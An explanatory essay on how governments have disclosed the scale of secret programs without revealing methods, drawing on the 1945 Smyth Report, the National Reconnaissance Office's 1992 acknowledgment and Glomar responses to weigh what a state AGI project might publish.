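# Publishing the Scale of a Secret Program Without Its Secrets: Precedents and Their Use for a State AGI Project

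## What does it mean to publish a secret program's scale but not its secrets?

The United States has published how many nuclear warheads it held but never how to build one. Some governments have likewise released the total of a secret budget, or a yearly count of surveillance orders, without disclosing what the money bought or how the surveillance worked. The same practice could apply to a state program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some people in Washington want the government to run. Any state that runs one will have to decide what to tell its citizens, its legislators and its rivals.

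A *state AGI project* is a government-owned or government-directed program to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A *scale fact* is a fact about how large a program is or how far it has come, such as its budget, its computing power or the level its models reach. A *method secret* is knowledge of how to do the work, which would let someone else repeat it. A rough way to tell them apart is that someone who learns a scale fact knows more about the program but still cannot do what it does.

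### What classification is

Classification is the legal system a government uses to mark information as secret, limit who may see it and punish people who pass it on. In the United States, an official has to judge how much damage a disclosure would do. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set three levels: Confidential for information whose release would probably damage national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Readers need a security clearance and a reason to know the information. The order bars officials from classifying something merely to hide lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment. It also lets them classify a collection of individually harmless items if the collection reveals more than the items do separately. This provision addresses mosaic inference, in which someone works out a secret from harmless pieces.

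Nuclear weapons fall under a separate, stricter regime. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data on the design and manufacture of a weapon are secret from the moment they exist, without an official having to classify them. The Act gives AI techniques no such status, and the 2009 order covers only information that the government owns, controls or pays someone to produce. So if a private company finds a better way to train a model, the method is ordinarily a trade secret. If a state AGI project made the same discovery, it could be a state secret, and whoever leaked it could go to prison. Moving the same work into government would therefore change what outsiders may lawfully learn.

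### What an AI program has to hide

Training a modern AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on text, images and other data. Researchers call this work *compute* and usually measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a study of how to make a US-run AGI project less dangerous, describes a rule that used this unit. A 2023 order by President Biden required companies to notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and to hand over the results of certain safety tests. The rule lapsed in January 2025.

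Total compute is about as pure a fact about scale as there is in AI. It depends largely on how many chips a program has and how long it runs them, and anyone with enough money and electricity can buy both. A single chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, but a hundred thousand such chips would need less than twelve days.

Training a model produces a long list of numbers, the *model weights*, and whoever copies them has the model. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters (in practice another word for weights), according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times (Chen and Gu, 2026). At one byte per weight, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Weights are an awkward case for the distinction between scale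 and method, because a thief can run a stolen model without understanding how it was made. The weights themselves are more like a finished warhead than a blueprint, but the *number* of weights is a fact about scale.

*Algorithmic secrets* are method secrets because they are unpublished techniques that make training cheaper or models better. Some are short enough to explain in one conversation, which makes them hard to keep secret.

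*Capability evaluations*, finally, are tests of what a model can do. Some resemble school exams in mathematics or programming. Others test whether a model could do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or copy itself to other machines. A score on such a test is a scale fact, but the questions may not be, because a detailed test of weapons knowledge can itself contain some of that knowledge.

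### Where the line blurs

Facts about a secret program's scale can be dangerous to publish, as can details of its methods, because a total can reveal a priority, a weakness or a rate of progress.

Priorities are the easiest to infer from published figures. If a project's budget triples while the rest of the defense budget stands still, foreign analysts can tell what the government now cares about most. A project that reports plenty of chips but poor scores on tests of computer defense reveals a weakness. Analysts need only two figures and their dates to work out a rate of progress. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an example from commercial AI, in which OpenAI's o1 model scored 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and its successor o3 scored 25% a few months later. Both models are long out of date, but competitors at the time could tell from the jump that something in OpenAI's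 approach was working unusually well.

*Effective compute*, which developers often track, is a subtler case and involves arithmetic that any rival could do. It adjusts the raw total for better techniques. If a new method halves the FLOP needed to reach a given level of skill, the same chips deliver twice the effective compute. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers it to raw training compute as a guide to capability, and notes that in 2025 OpenAI's safety rules called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold rise and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold rise.

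Suppose a state AGI project published both figures for its newest model: 10^27 FLOP of actual compute and 10^28 of effective compute, measured against the methods everyone knew the year before. A rival could divide one by the other and learn that the project had found a tenfold saving, though not what the saving was. Strictly speaking, the project would have revealed no secret method, but a research director who knows that a tenfold saving exists will look for it harder than one who doesn't. Publishing only one of the figures would be much safer.

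### How a release can do harm

The most obvious harm is that a release helps someone copy the work. Disclosing methods causes most of this harm, although a sufficiently detailed fact about scale can be nearly as harmful. A competitor would learn little about technique from the project's total compute, but a breakdown by stage of training would show where the project's researchers think the gains are.

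A release can also help a thief, who wants the weights and may not care about the recipe. It would help a thief to know which sites hold copies, how many people have access and which outside firms maintain the machines. Theft is a serious danger even if nothing is published. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to keep model weights from a determined state without government help.

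A hostile state that cannot copy or steal a model might instead try to wreck the data center, cut its power or corrupt the training. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a project's leaders should plan for sabotage and threats of military action as the work nears its final stages. If that is right, the sensitive facts about scale are the ones about timing. A budget total from two years ago would help a saboteur very little, but an announcement that the decisive training run starts in March would help a good deal.

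The last harm is that a rival uses the release to judge how hard to race. Hiding methods does almost nothing to prevent this, because a foreign government needs no technical knowledge to double its own spending. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a US project keep a special division to follow adversaries' AI progress, and the adversaries would probably keep one too. It is much less clear how they would react to a given figure. A rival that sees a large number might start a crash program out of fear or decide that the race is lost, while one that sees a small number might relax or try to overtake. Publishing no figure also affects rivals, because planners who lack one tend to assume a bad one.

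### What release is for

Against these harms stand five reasons to publish anything at all.

People who pay for a program have some claim to know what it costs. In the United States, Article I of the Constitution calls for a public statement of government receipts and spending "from time to time". A public figure also supports control by the legislature, which votes the money and can attach conditions or withdraw it. Cleared committees can learn far more in closed sessions than any public report would contain, which is a fair argument for secrecy, but a legislator cannot use a figure learned there to persuade voters, or most colleagues, that it is too high.

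Public debate needs less detail than legislative control does, but the detail it does need has to be public. Citizens could reasonably want a say in whether to build AGI at all, and how fast. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government-led project should keep open the option of abandoning the race if the evidence suggests that nobody can finish it safely. Outsiders can hardly press for that option without some idea of how far the project has come.

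A state may publish a program's scale to reassure rivals, a purpose that diplomats think about much more than citizens do. A state that believes its opponent is far ahead may take risks it would avoid if it knew the truth. Publication can help if the truth is reassuring and the rival believes it.

The remaining purpose is to limit abuse of power. A small group in sole control of very capable AI might use it against political opponents or to escape elections and courts. Hastings-Woodhouse lists "internal power grabs" among the emergencies a project should prepare for. The proposed safeguards include a board with legal power to block major decisions, auditors, a channel for dissent and protection for whistleblowers. Technical staff would send reports at regular intervals, at set increases in effective compute, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. Every report would go to the board,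 nominated executive-branch officials, and internal audit and risk teams.

Every recipient in this design sits inside the project or the executive branch, where an abuse of power would probably start. Experts with full access can judge a test result far better than newspaper readers can, so a few published figures could not replace the board. But they would give outsiders a reason to ask why, for example, the compute had quadrupled when the declared purpose had not changed.

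### State AGI projects in December 2026

By early December 2026, no government had publicly announced a program that fits the definition of a state AGI project. The best-known proposal for one comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists it first among its key recommendations, asking Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

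The commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but also as systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a different threshold. If a government announced that it had "reached AGI" by this definition, no one else would know which threshold it meant.

*US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong's report for Reuters, says the commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies but offered no specific investment strategy. They also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest in a scheme that puts government orders ahead of others. Suppliers have to see the rating to obey it, so many firms would learn how highly the government ranked the project, regardless of what the government published.

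So far, the Manhattan Project label has spread further than the proposal for a state AGI project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. But frontier models remain inside private laboratories, and Gibbons points out that the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic still make the consequential decisions about releasing advanced models. Whether the models should stay in private hands is disputed. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants them out of the hands of "oligarchs", while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite view, as its title indicates.

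On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, tasked with "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America in the lead (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Its four leaders include the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, and the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no budget or statutory authority and that its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with companies, consumers and other groups. Its name is not evidence of a project to build superintelligence, because five days earlier Trump had ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

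The US government runs a large AI program, the Genesis Mission, and is open about its size. The Department of Energy leads the program, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). That is a goal for science rather than for AGI. Washenko's *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (2026) puts the total at $5 billion, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the number of first-year projects at 297. Private firms including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are contributing AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026).

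In July 2026, seven Chinese government departments opened bidding on 24 sets of technology tasks in six major areas, including AI (Ma, 2026, *China launches innovation task program targeting AI, robotics and key tech*, Global Times). Spreading tasks among competing bidders is a familiar kind of industrial policy and doesn't look much like a single project to build AGI.

The newest entrant is Europe's EFAI, a joint research effort that seven countries launched on December 2, 2026. The French presidency presented it as a step toward "sovereign" AI in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). EFAI is a nonprofit laboratory that combines public computing time with €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than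 €1 billion and a start in the second quarter of 2027. The larger sum presumably includes the public share.

Readers can also estimate a program's training capacity from a single figure about its scale. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI, un laboratoire de recherche* (2026) puts EFAI's computing time at 100 million chip-hours a year. Le Fil IA is a machine-written news digest that no person checks before publication, so the number needs confirming. If it is right, it equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. At 10^15 operations a second each, they would perform about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP a year, enough for three training runs at the old American reporting threshold. EFAI describes itself as an open laboratory and has little reason to object to such estimates.

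A government that minded the public knowing about its program would not have announced it. The Manhattan Project ran for about three years before President Truman told the public it existed, so the lack of an announced state AGI project in 2026 is only weak evidence that there is none.

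## What did the 1945 Smyth Report publish, and did it help the Soviet Union?

President Truman announced the Manhattan Project on August 6, 1945, the day an American bomber destroyed Hiroshima. By August 12, the army had published a book-length history of the project, with chapters on nuclear physics, the production of plutonium and the separation of uranium. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, wrote it, and it soon became known as the Smyth Report. In a piece also titled *The Smyth Report*, the historian Wellerstein (2017) says he knows of no other secret weapon whose concise history came out within days of its first use.

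### How the report came about

Smyth discussed a public report in the fall of 1943 with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, and James Conant, a chemist and senior project administrator. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, assigned Smyth to write it the following spring. Smyth recalled in his 1962 defense of the report, *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, that nobody knew while he was writing whether it would ever be published.

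The Smyth Report's backers wanted it for opposite reasons. Conant and Vannevar Bush, who coordinated American war research, thought citizens could not decide what to do about the bomb without the basic facts. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know* quotes their September 1944 letter to the Secretary of War, in which they asked for a "rather detailed history" that would give the essential science and credit the scientists.

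Groves wanted the report to set a limit on what people could say. About 500,000 people had worked on the project, and after Hiroshima all of them would have a story to tell and no clear idea which parts were still secret. Anyone could repeat what was in the report, but Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more risked prosecution under the Espionage Act. Wellerstein traces this approach to Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, where Groves had once tried to stop the local press from printing anything. Reporters went digging when they were told nothing, but if they were given a little information they tended to print it and move on. The report therefore had the support of both those who wanted to reveal as much as possible and those who wanted to reveal as little as possible.

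Smyth first wrote a very full draft, on the understanding that the secret parts would be removed later. He worked at Princeton behind barred windows, under round-the-clock armed guard. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, then checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph against written rules. The British, as partners in the project, also had to consent. James Chadwick, their chief scientist on the project, read the manuscript with alarm but came to think that such a report might help protect the facts that really mattered.

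The decision on whether to release the report went to Truman on August 9, the day of the Nagasaki bombing. Bush recalled in a memoir that Truman heard both sides and said he was sorry such choices fell to him. Truman then told them to release it. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, officials considered the words "Atomic Bombs" so sensitive that they planned to add them with a rubber stamp at the last moment. In the rush, the army forgot to stamp almost all the copies, so the long subtitle became the title.

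### The rules for what went in

Smyth and Tolman drew up the rules in the spring of 1945, and Conant approved them. They were the first that anyone had written for releasing facts about the bomb. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, gives the text, which has three parts with two alternatives in each:

- Worth publishing: the fact is important to a reasonable understanding of the whole project, or it has true scientific interest and would probably help scientists in the United States.
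- Known or guessable: competent scientists generally know the fact already, or they could deduce or guess it from existing knowledge plus the news that the project had succeeded.
- Harmless or cheap to find: the fact has "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs", or a small group of competent scientists could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. The rules set the size of the group at 15, with no more than five senior people.

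Anything about the actual construction of a bomb stayed out altogether.

It is unclear how the three parts of the rules combine. The original text puts "and" between the parts on worth and guessing, but "or" between the parts on guessing and harm. Quist thinks a fact had to satisfy all three parts. Wellerstein describes the rules as requiring that a fact be already known, pretty obvious, or without real bearing on production, which means it had to satisfy only one of the last two parts.

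The finished report fits Wellerstein's version better. Smyth devoted a chapter to gaseous diffusion, one of the methods the project used to separate uranium isotopes on an industrial scale. Under Quist's version, the censors should have cut the fact that this method worked, because it bears on making bombs and no college laboratory could have established it in a year. They presumably let it through because a physicist who knew that the bomb worked could guess it.

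The test of 15 scientists is the most original part of the rules because it measures a secret by the work needed to rediscover it. If a group that small can find a fact in a year, hiding it adds at most 15 person-years to a rival's work, which is trivial for a government that can assign thousands of people. The limit to a college laboratory matters as much as the number of scientists. Smyth wrote to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, that Groves wanted to remove the metallurgy and much of the chemistry because an average scientist could not get the materials to repeat the work. Smyth added that he was "not entirely clear how this criterion should be applied".

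The test is cautious when applied to one fact at a time, because it withholds many facts that a large state could find on its own. But the rules don't address the combined effect of publishing many facts together. A hundred facts that would each take a small group a year to find would save a rival a good deal of work if they all appeared in one book.

The clause about the project's success also has a large effect. Before Hiroshima, a foreign physicist might suspect that a bomb was possible but could not be sure that it was worth the effort. Afterward, the physicist could work backward from the result and make reasonable guesses at some of the secrets. The editors seem to have worried that this allowed too much into the report. Wellerstein notes that as late as July 31 they changed "that it can be deduced" to "that it will surely be deduced".

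The physics of fission easily passes the test for release. It was essential to any account of the project, it was already public, and a college laboratory could have repeated the basic measurements. Nuclear fission is the splitting of an atom's nucleus. In uranium, it releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Smyth pointed out in 1962 that scientists everywhere knew this before the American project began. They also knew that the isotope uranium-235 splits more readily than the common uranium-238.

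Implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives, was certainly important to understanding the project, but it fails the test for publication. The idea itself took few resources, since the physicist Seth Neddermeyer proposed it at a Los Alamos conference in April 1943. Making it work took much longer. Oppenheimer told Smyth in April 1945 that the laboratory had got the fundamentals "licked" only in the past few months. One of the best-equipped laboratories in the world had needed about two years, so 15 people at a college would not have managed it in one. The ban on construction details would have kept it out of the report in any case.

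The censors could release part of a subject and withhold the rest, as they did with gaseous diffusion. In this process, engineers pump a uranium gas through a porous barrier, and the molecules that contain uranium-235 pass through slightly more often because they are lighter. The two kinds of molecule have masses of 349 and 352 units, and speed varies inversely with the square root of mass, so the lighter ones move only about 0.4% faster. Any competent physicist could do that calculation, and Smyth explained the principle. The barrier's composition and manufacture met none of the rules' conditions for release. Nobody could guess them, they were obviously relevant to production, and Smyth thought readers could understand the project without them. According to Wellerstein, they were still largely secret in 2017.

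### What stayed in and what came out

Smyth named people and places freely. In the chapter on Los Alamos, he described a former boarding school at the end of a winding mountain road, named Oppenheimer as director and listed universities that had sent staff. Groves had asked for more names because he feared that people who felt overlooked would give away secrets while claiming credit in public.

The report also outlined the whole effort. A foreign planner could learn from the chapter titles alone that the Americans had worked on plutonium and on two methods of separating uranium isotopes, one using gas and the other electromagnets. This outline revealed more than the program's scale, but it fell well short of instructions for building a bomb.

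The published report left out most of what a reader would have needed to build a bomb. Smyth could describe the problem of designing a working weapon, but not the attempts to solve it. He had already left out nearly all the numerical constants, and the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry were then removed. Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources, got two paragraphs, and the Los Alamos chapter hardly goes past April 1943. Time's August 1945 article *Atomic Age* could report from it that a bomb needed a "critical size" of material and a heavy "tamper" to hold it together as the explosion began, and suggested the gold in Fort Knox as a source of heavy metal. Even so, outsiders could build on what remained, and a 1951 estimate of the US warhead stockpile started from the report.

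The cuts were hard to see. The chapter on gaseous diffusion only hints at how badly the uranium gas corroded the plant and omits the solution, a nickel coating, yet a layman would think the chapter was detailed. The cuts also made the bomb look like the work of physicists, though in August 1944 the physics divisions at Los Alamos had about 20% of the staff, compared with 22% in chemistry and 28% in engineering and ordnance. Chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters for years. Wellerstein, following the historian Rebecca Press Schwartz, says the report favored physics because basic physics was the easiest part to release and because Smyth was a physicist.

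Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, goes much further, calling the book an intelligence operation meant to make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. That seems wrong, or at least overstated. Smyth told readers in the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945) that secrecy had affected both the content and the emphasis, and that "many interesting developments" were missing. It would be odd to print that warning in a work of deception. Graham also doesn't name any foreign program that lost time because of the book.

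### The deleted sentence

The censors were less successful with a cut they made after publication, which concerned reactor poisoning. When uranium splits in a reactor, some of the fragments absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction, an effect physicists call poisoning. Engineers at Hanford unexpectedly ran into a severe case caused by a form of xenon.

Groves considered the poisoning effect in the Hanford reactors a borderline secret while Smyth was writing. In the army's edition of August 1945, Smyth wrote that this unforeseen effect had very nearly kept the reactors from operating. Someone removed the sentence before Princeton University Press published its edition in September.

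The Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their text includes, word for word, the sentence that edition omitted. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who examined the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet technical reader had studied the report in great detail and that Americans should assume the information in that sentence was no longer secret. Most of the other differences between the American editions were trivial, such as first names in place of initials, so anyone who compared them would notice that the censors had removed a remark about reactors and would wonder why.

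The importance of this story is easy to overstate. The British edition of 1945 and a US government reprint in 1947 still contained the sentence, so the censorship was inconsistent, and the translators may just have wanted a complete text. The sentence also left out the most useful information, which was the name of the element and the numbers. In 1962 Smyth listed xenon's abnormal absorption of neutrons among the "major secrets not disclosed". But the sentence did disclose the warning. A reactor designer who knows that an unexpected poison nearly stopped Hanford will look for one, and may leave a margin for it, before knowing what it is.

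### Did the report help the Soviet Union?

The Soviet government clearly valued the report. Printers had set the translation in type by mid-November 1945, and a state publishing house that specialized in railways published about 30,000 copies in January 1946. Many went to scientists and engineers in the Soviet bomb program, who consulted the report when they met obstacles. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn had a copy for two nights in a labor camp and later lectured on it to fellow prisoners.

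Whether the report did much harm depends on whether a country starting late most needs the general picture or the details. Groves thought it needed the details, and believed that foreigners would learn the general picture from newspapers anyway, including which methods had worked and roughly how. His critics thought the general picture mattered more, because a country that knew which approach to take would work out the details as it went. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the American project, attacked the report publicly that September, though Wellerstein thinks he did so mainly to criticize Groves. Lewis Strauss, a member of the civilian commission that took over from the army, called it "a serious breach of security" in 1947. Dwight Eisenhower complained in 1952, shortly before he became president, that it had even given the exact locations of the production plants.

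The strongest support for the critics probably comes from Bertrand Goldschmidt, who worked on the French bomb. He called the report's details invaluable because nothing helps a large research effort more than knowing in advance which approaches can succeed. The Americans had pursued several routes at once, at enormous cost, partly because they could not tell which would work. A latecomer with the report could concentrate on one. Goldschmidt still thought publication was wise on balance, because total silence would have made the public more eager for information and led to leaks.

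Smyth argued in 1962 that the real secret was out before the report appeared. Scientists all over the world knew the principles, but they did not know whether anyone could turn them into a practical weapon until Hiroshima showed that it was possible. "This was the great disclosure, an atomic bomb could be made," Smyth wrote. After that, he argued, any great industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could eventually build one, so secrecy could affect only the date. Quist likewise lists Hiroshima as the first disclosure, Nagasaki as the second, because it showed that plutonium would work, and the Smyth Report as the third.

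This argument is strong but incomplete. The explosions proved that a bomb was possible, but not which of several ways to make the material had worked on an industrial scale. After Hiroshima, a Soviet planner could guess that gaseous diffusion had succeeded, and the report confirmed it. The guessing rule treats a guess and a confirmation as much the same, but the difference would matter to somebody about to spend a large part of a ruined country's budget.

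Smyth also pointed out that the United States never officially released information about the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union built one "with great rapidity". This is good evidence that withholding information does not stop a capable rival. But by then the Soviets had an experienced program and had already built an atomic bomb, so the example does little to show that the Smyth Report did no harm.

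Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the implosion bomb, the kind of information Groves and Tolman had kept out of the report. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was largely a copy of that design. Smyth wrote that the discovery of the spying removed any doubt he had about publishing. But he conceded that nobody could have taken the spies into account in 1945, so they cannot justify the decision made then. The spying also matters only for the Soviet Union. A country without a spy like Fuchs would have depended more on published information.

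Smyth was not a neutral judge, and he was writing 17 years later. Wellerstein cites the historian Michael Gordin, who has argued that participants' memoirs are a poor guide to what they thought before Hiroshima because attitudes changed so much afterward. But Smyth was careful on the central question. He considered it "quite impossible to estimate" how much other countries owed to American publications or to secret intelligence, and guessed that neither mattered much compared with the basic principles and the certainty of success. The report probably did help the Soviet Union by confirming which methods could work, but spies probably gave it more of what it needed to build its first bomb. Nobody can say how many months the report saved. Smyth thought that even a delay of a year or two would not have mattered much by 1962, but he wrote that knowing that no war had happened.

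Those months have to be weighed against the report's benefit to Americans. It was on the *New York Times* bestseller list from October 1945 to January 1946, while the country was arguing over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy. Congress chose civilians in 1946. Smyth found it difficult to see how that debate, or the one over international control, could have taken place with less information.

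### The Tolman Committee

The Smyth Report set the limit on what project staff could say, but within three months Groves needed a more general policy. Scientists were pressing for more freedom and contractors wanted to release reports on their wartime work, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the Energy Department's technical information office (OSTI). In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft the policy. Tolman's committee of scientists, which included Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, first met on November 13 and delivered a report four days later.

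The committee listed eight grounds for releasing information and three for withholding it: harm to military security, to the American position in international talks, and to patents. One ground for release, a looser version of the 15-scientist test, covered whatever people could readily learn from theory or minor experiments. The members considered adding a ground for information that nobody could keep secret anyway, but decided this was not a proper reason for release.

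They also sorted the project's work into topics to release at once, topics to consider releasing and topics to keep secret. They advised against circulating the full list because it gave an overall picture of the project. Each reviewer would get only the part needed for their job.

Declassification was slow. At first the army refused to publish anything the guide did not list as releasable, until scientists complained that this left no room for judgment. Reviewers had cleared about 500 documents by the end of 1946, but many outside scientists dismissed them as insignificant. In August 1946, four senior reviewers told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information", and that trying to keep them secret for even a year or two was bad for the country.

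Tolman's committee did not believe that hiding scientific information could add to national security in the long term. It thought there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that such control would "weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years on.

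## What changes when a state admits that a secret agency exists?

From 1961 to 1992, the US government officially kept secret the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which built and ran American spy satellites. No event exposed the NRO as Hiroshima had exposed the Manhattan Project. Admitting that an agency exists is the least a government can reveal about a program's scale, because it shows only that there is a program. But a government can hardly publish a budget or name a director for an agency it doesn't admit to having.

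### How an open program became secret

American satellite reconnaissance began partly in the open. According to *Out of the Black* (Richelson, 2008), a history based on declassified memos, President Eisenhower ordered that SAMOS, the air force's satellite project, stay unclassified except for its operations, its pictures and work on sharper cameras. As late as April 1961, the Pentagon's unclassified telephone directory had an entry for satellite reconnaissance.

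In September 1961, the Pentagon and the CIA put their satellite programs under the new National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), and the whole effort became secret. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane the year before, and President Kennedy feared that Soviet leaders would feel compelled to attack satellites too if the United States publicly admitted using them to spy. By 1963, the office's name was classified Secret and the existence of the program it managed was classified Top Secret.

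The name of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) leaked despite official secrecy. The New York Times mentioned it in passing in 1971, a congressional committee printed it by mistake in 1973, and the Washington Post followed with a long article. For some years afterward, Pentagon press officers would confirm that the office existed if a reporter asked. They stopped after 1980, possibly because a consultant's paper on declassifying the office had drawn a senior NRO official's attention to the practice.

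### The case for and against

In the early 1970s the NRO's director, John McLucas, suggested to CIA director Richard Helms that the government acknowledge the office's existence. Helms feared a "slippery slope" from a harmless disclosure to damaging ones.

The National Reconnaissance Office's *USIB Meeting on NRO Security Posture* (1974), a declassified file, contains a much fuller version of the argument. A working group had compared seven levels of openness, and the heads of the intelligence agencies then met to discuss its report. The group feared that reporters who learned the agency's name would go on to ask about its staff, budget and contractors. It remarked that, apart from groups like the Mafia, no organization is known only by its name and its leaders. A contractor's name can also reveal a program's purpose. If people learned that Eastman Kodak was involved, for example, they would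 guess that the satellites took photographs.

The diplomatic fear was that an official admission would oblige other governments to protest, just as they would if a country admitted to running human spies. Most governments already assumed that American satellites were photographing them, but they could ignore this as long as Washington said nothing. Brazil had proposed a treaty at the United Nations to regulate observation from space, and the group worried that friendly countries might withdraw the use of bases.

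The group also worried about Congress, where only committee chairmen and a few others knew about the office. Admitting the name would alert the other members and might bring ordinary budget procedures, more audits and slower management. The group listed ordinary budget procedures as both an advantage and a disadvantage.

The main argument for openness was that people take a government's real secrets less seriously when it also treats a name from the newspapers as a state secret. William Colby, who headed the CIA by 1974, wanted to go further and admit to satellite photography itself. General Lew Allen, head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, replied that questions about photographic satellites would lead to questions about satellites that intercept signals. Admiral de Poix of the Defense Intelligence Agency instead expected photography to be a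 "lightning rod" that would draw attention away from more sensitive work.

The group recommended declassifying the name, and the NRO's director agreed, but the government took another 18 years to do it. In 1979, staff working for CIA director Stansfield Turner on a reform of secrecy rules wrote that the name failed "to meet the test of classification", but the Carter administration left office before carrying out the reform. Turner still had to invent a false name for the office in a 1991 magazine article.

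### The announcement of September 1992

In 1992, the NRO came under pressure to make its name public. Far more people in government were using its satellites' products, and both the Senate intelligence committee and a review panel led by Robert Fuhrman, a former Lockheed executive, wanted the name released. Martin Faga, by then the NRO's director, agreed, although its security staff apparently preferred to keep the office hidden.

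The Department of Defense's one-page announcement, *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992), gave the office's mission, chain of command, Pentagon address and telephone number, and named its director and two deputies. It ended by stating that nothing else about the office was declassified. Officials had considered releasing the office's internal structure and the existence of signals satellites, but left both out.

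Daily life at the NRO changed very little at first. Faga told employees to keep saying in public only that they worked for their parent organization, such as the air force or the navy. According to Richelson, a memo on the first days of openness covered which entrances employees should use to avoid reporters.

### "Neither confirm nor deny"

Officials who don't want to admit something, but don't want to lie about it either, can refuse to confirm or deny it. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The cover story was that the billionaire Howard Hughes was mining the seabed. After the press exposed the operation, the journalist Harriet Phillippi requested records of the CIA's attempts to keep editors from publishing the story. The CIA answered that it could neither confirm nor deny that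 it had any. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court required the agency to justify that answer in public as fully as it could.

The reply works only if an agency also uses it when it has nothing to hide. Suppose a reporter asks about ten rumored programs, of which two are real. If the agency denies the eight false ones and refuses to discuss the others, it has identified the two real ones. It therefore has to refuse all ten questions, so it can't clear itself of false accusations. The 1974 working group saw a similar danger in declassifying accurate leaks, because reporters and spies could use the official response to learn which leaks were true.

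Allen told the 1974 meeting that the government had never acknowledged its satellite programs but had benefited from never denying them. The Pentagon was less consistent about the NRO. Its press officers had confirmed for years that the office existed, so going back to silence could not keep that fact from reporters.

An agency that consistently refuses to confirm a secret program may still have to disclose it later. In 1999 the NRO gave a Glomar response, neither confirming nor denying that it had records, to a request about QUILL, a radar satellite it had launched once, in 1964. *Lifting the Veil on NRO Satellite Systems and Ground Stations* (Richelson, 2012) recounts that outside observers had identified the satellite by late 2001. When another request came in 2009, the office learned that it could no longer legally keep the program classified, and it released the program's history in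 2012. Courts also reject Glomar responses when officials have already disclosed the secret. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to confirm or deny that it had any records about drone strikes, because the president and other officials had discussed the strikes in public.

A state would need to start giving this reply about an AGI project before it had anything to hide. If officials denied running such a project one year and declined to comment the next, rivals would infer that one had started.

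### Giving secret agencies a legal footing

President Truman created the NSA in 1952 with a secret memorandum, and the government acknowledged it in stages. In 1957 a public manual of government organizations included a vague entry on the agency. Two years later, Congress passed a law that named the NSA but excused it from disclosing its activities or the names and number of its employees. In 1975 Allen, who had argued for silence the year before, had to testify publicly about the NSA's interception of Americans' messages. In 1978 Congress passed a law that required court orders for much intelligence wiretapping inside the United States. Press revelations and the Watergate scandal probably did more than acknowledgment to bring about the hearing and the law, but Congress would have found it very hard to hold a public hearing about an agency nobody could name.

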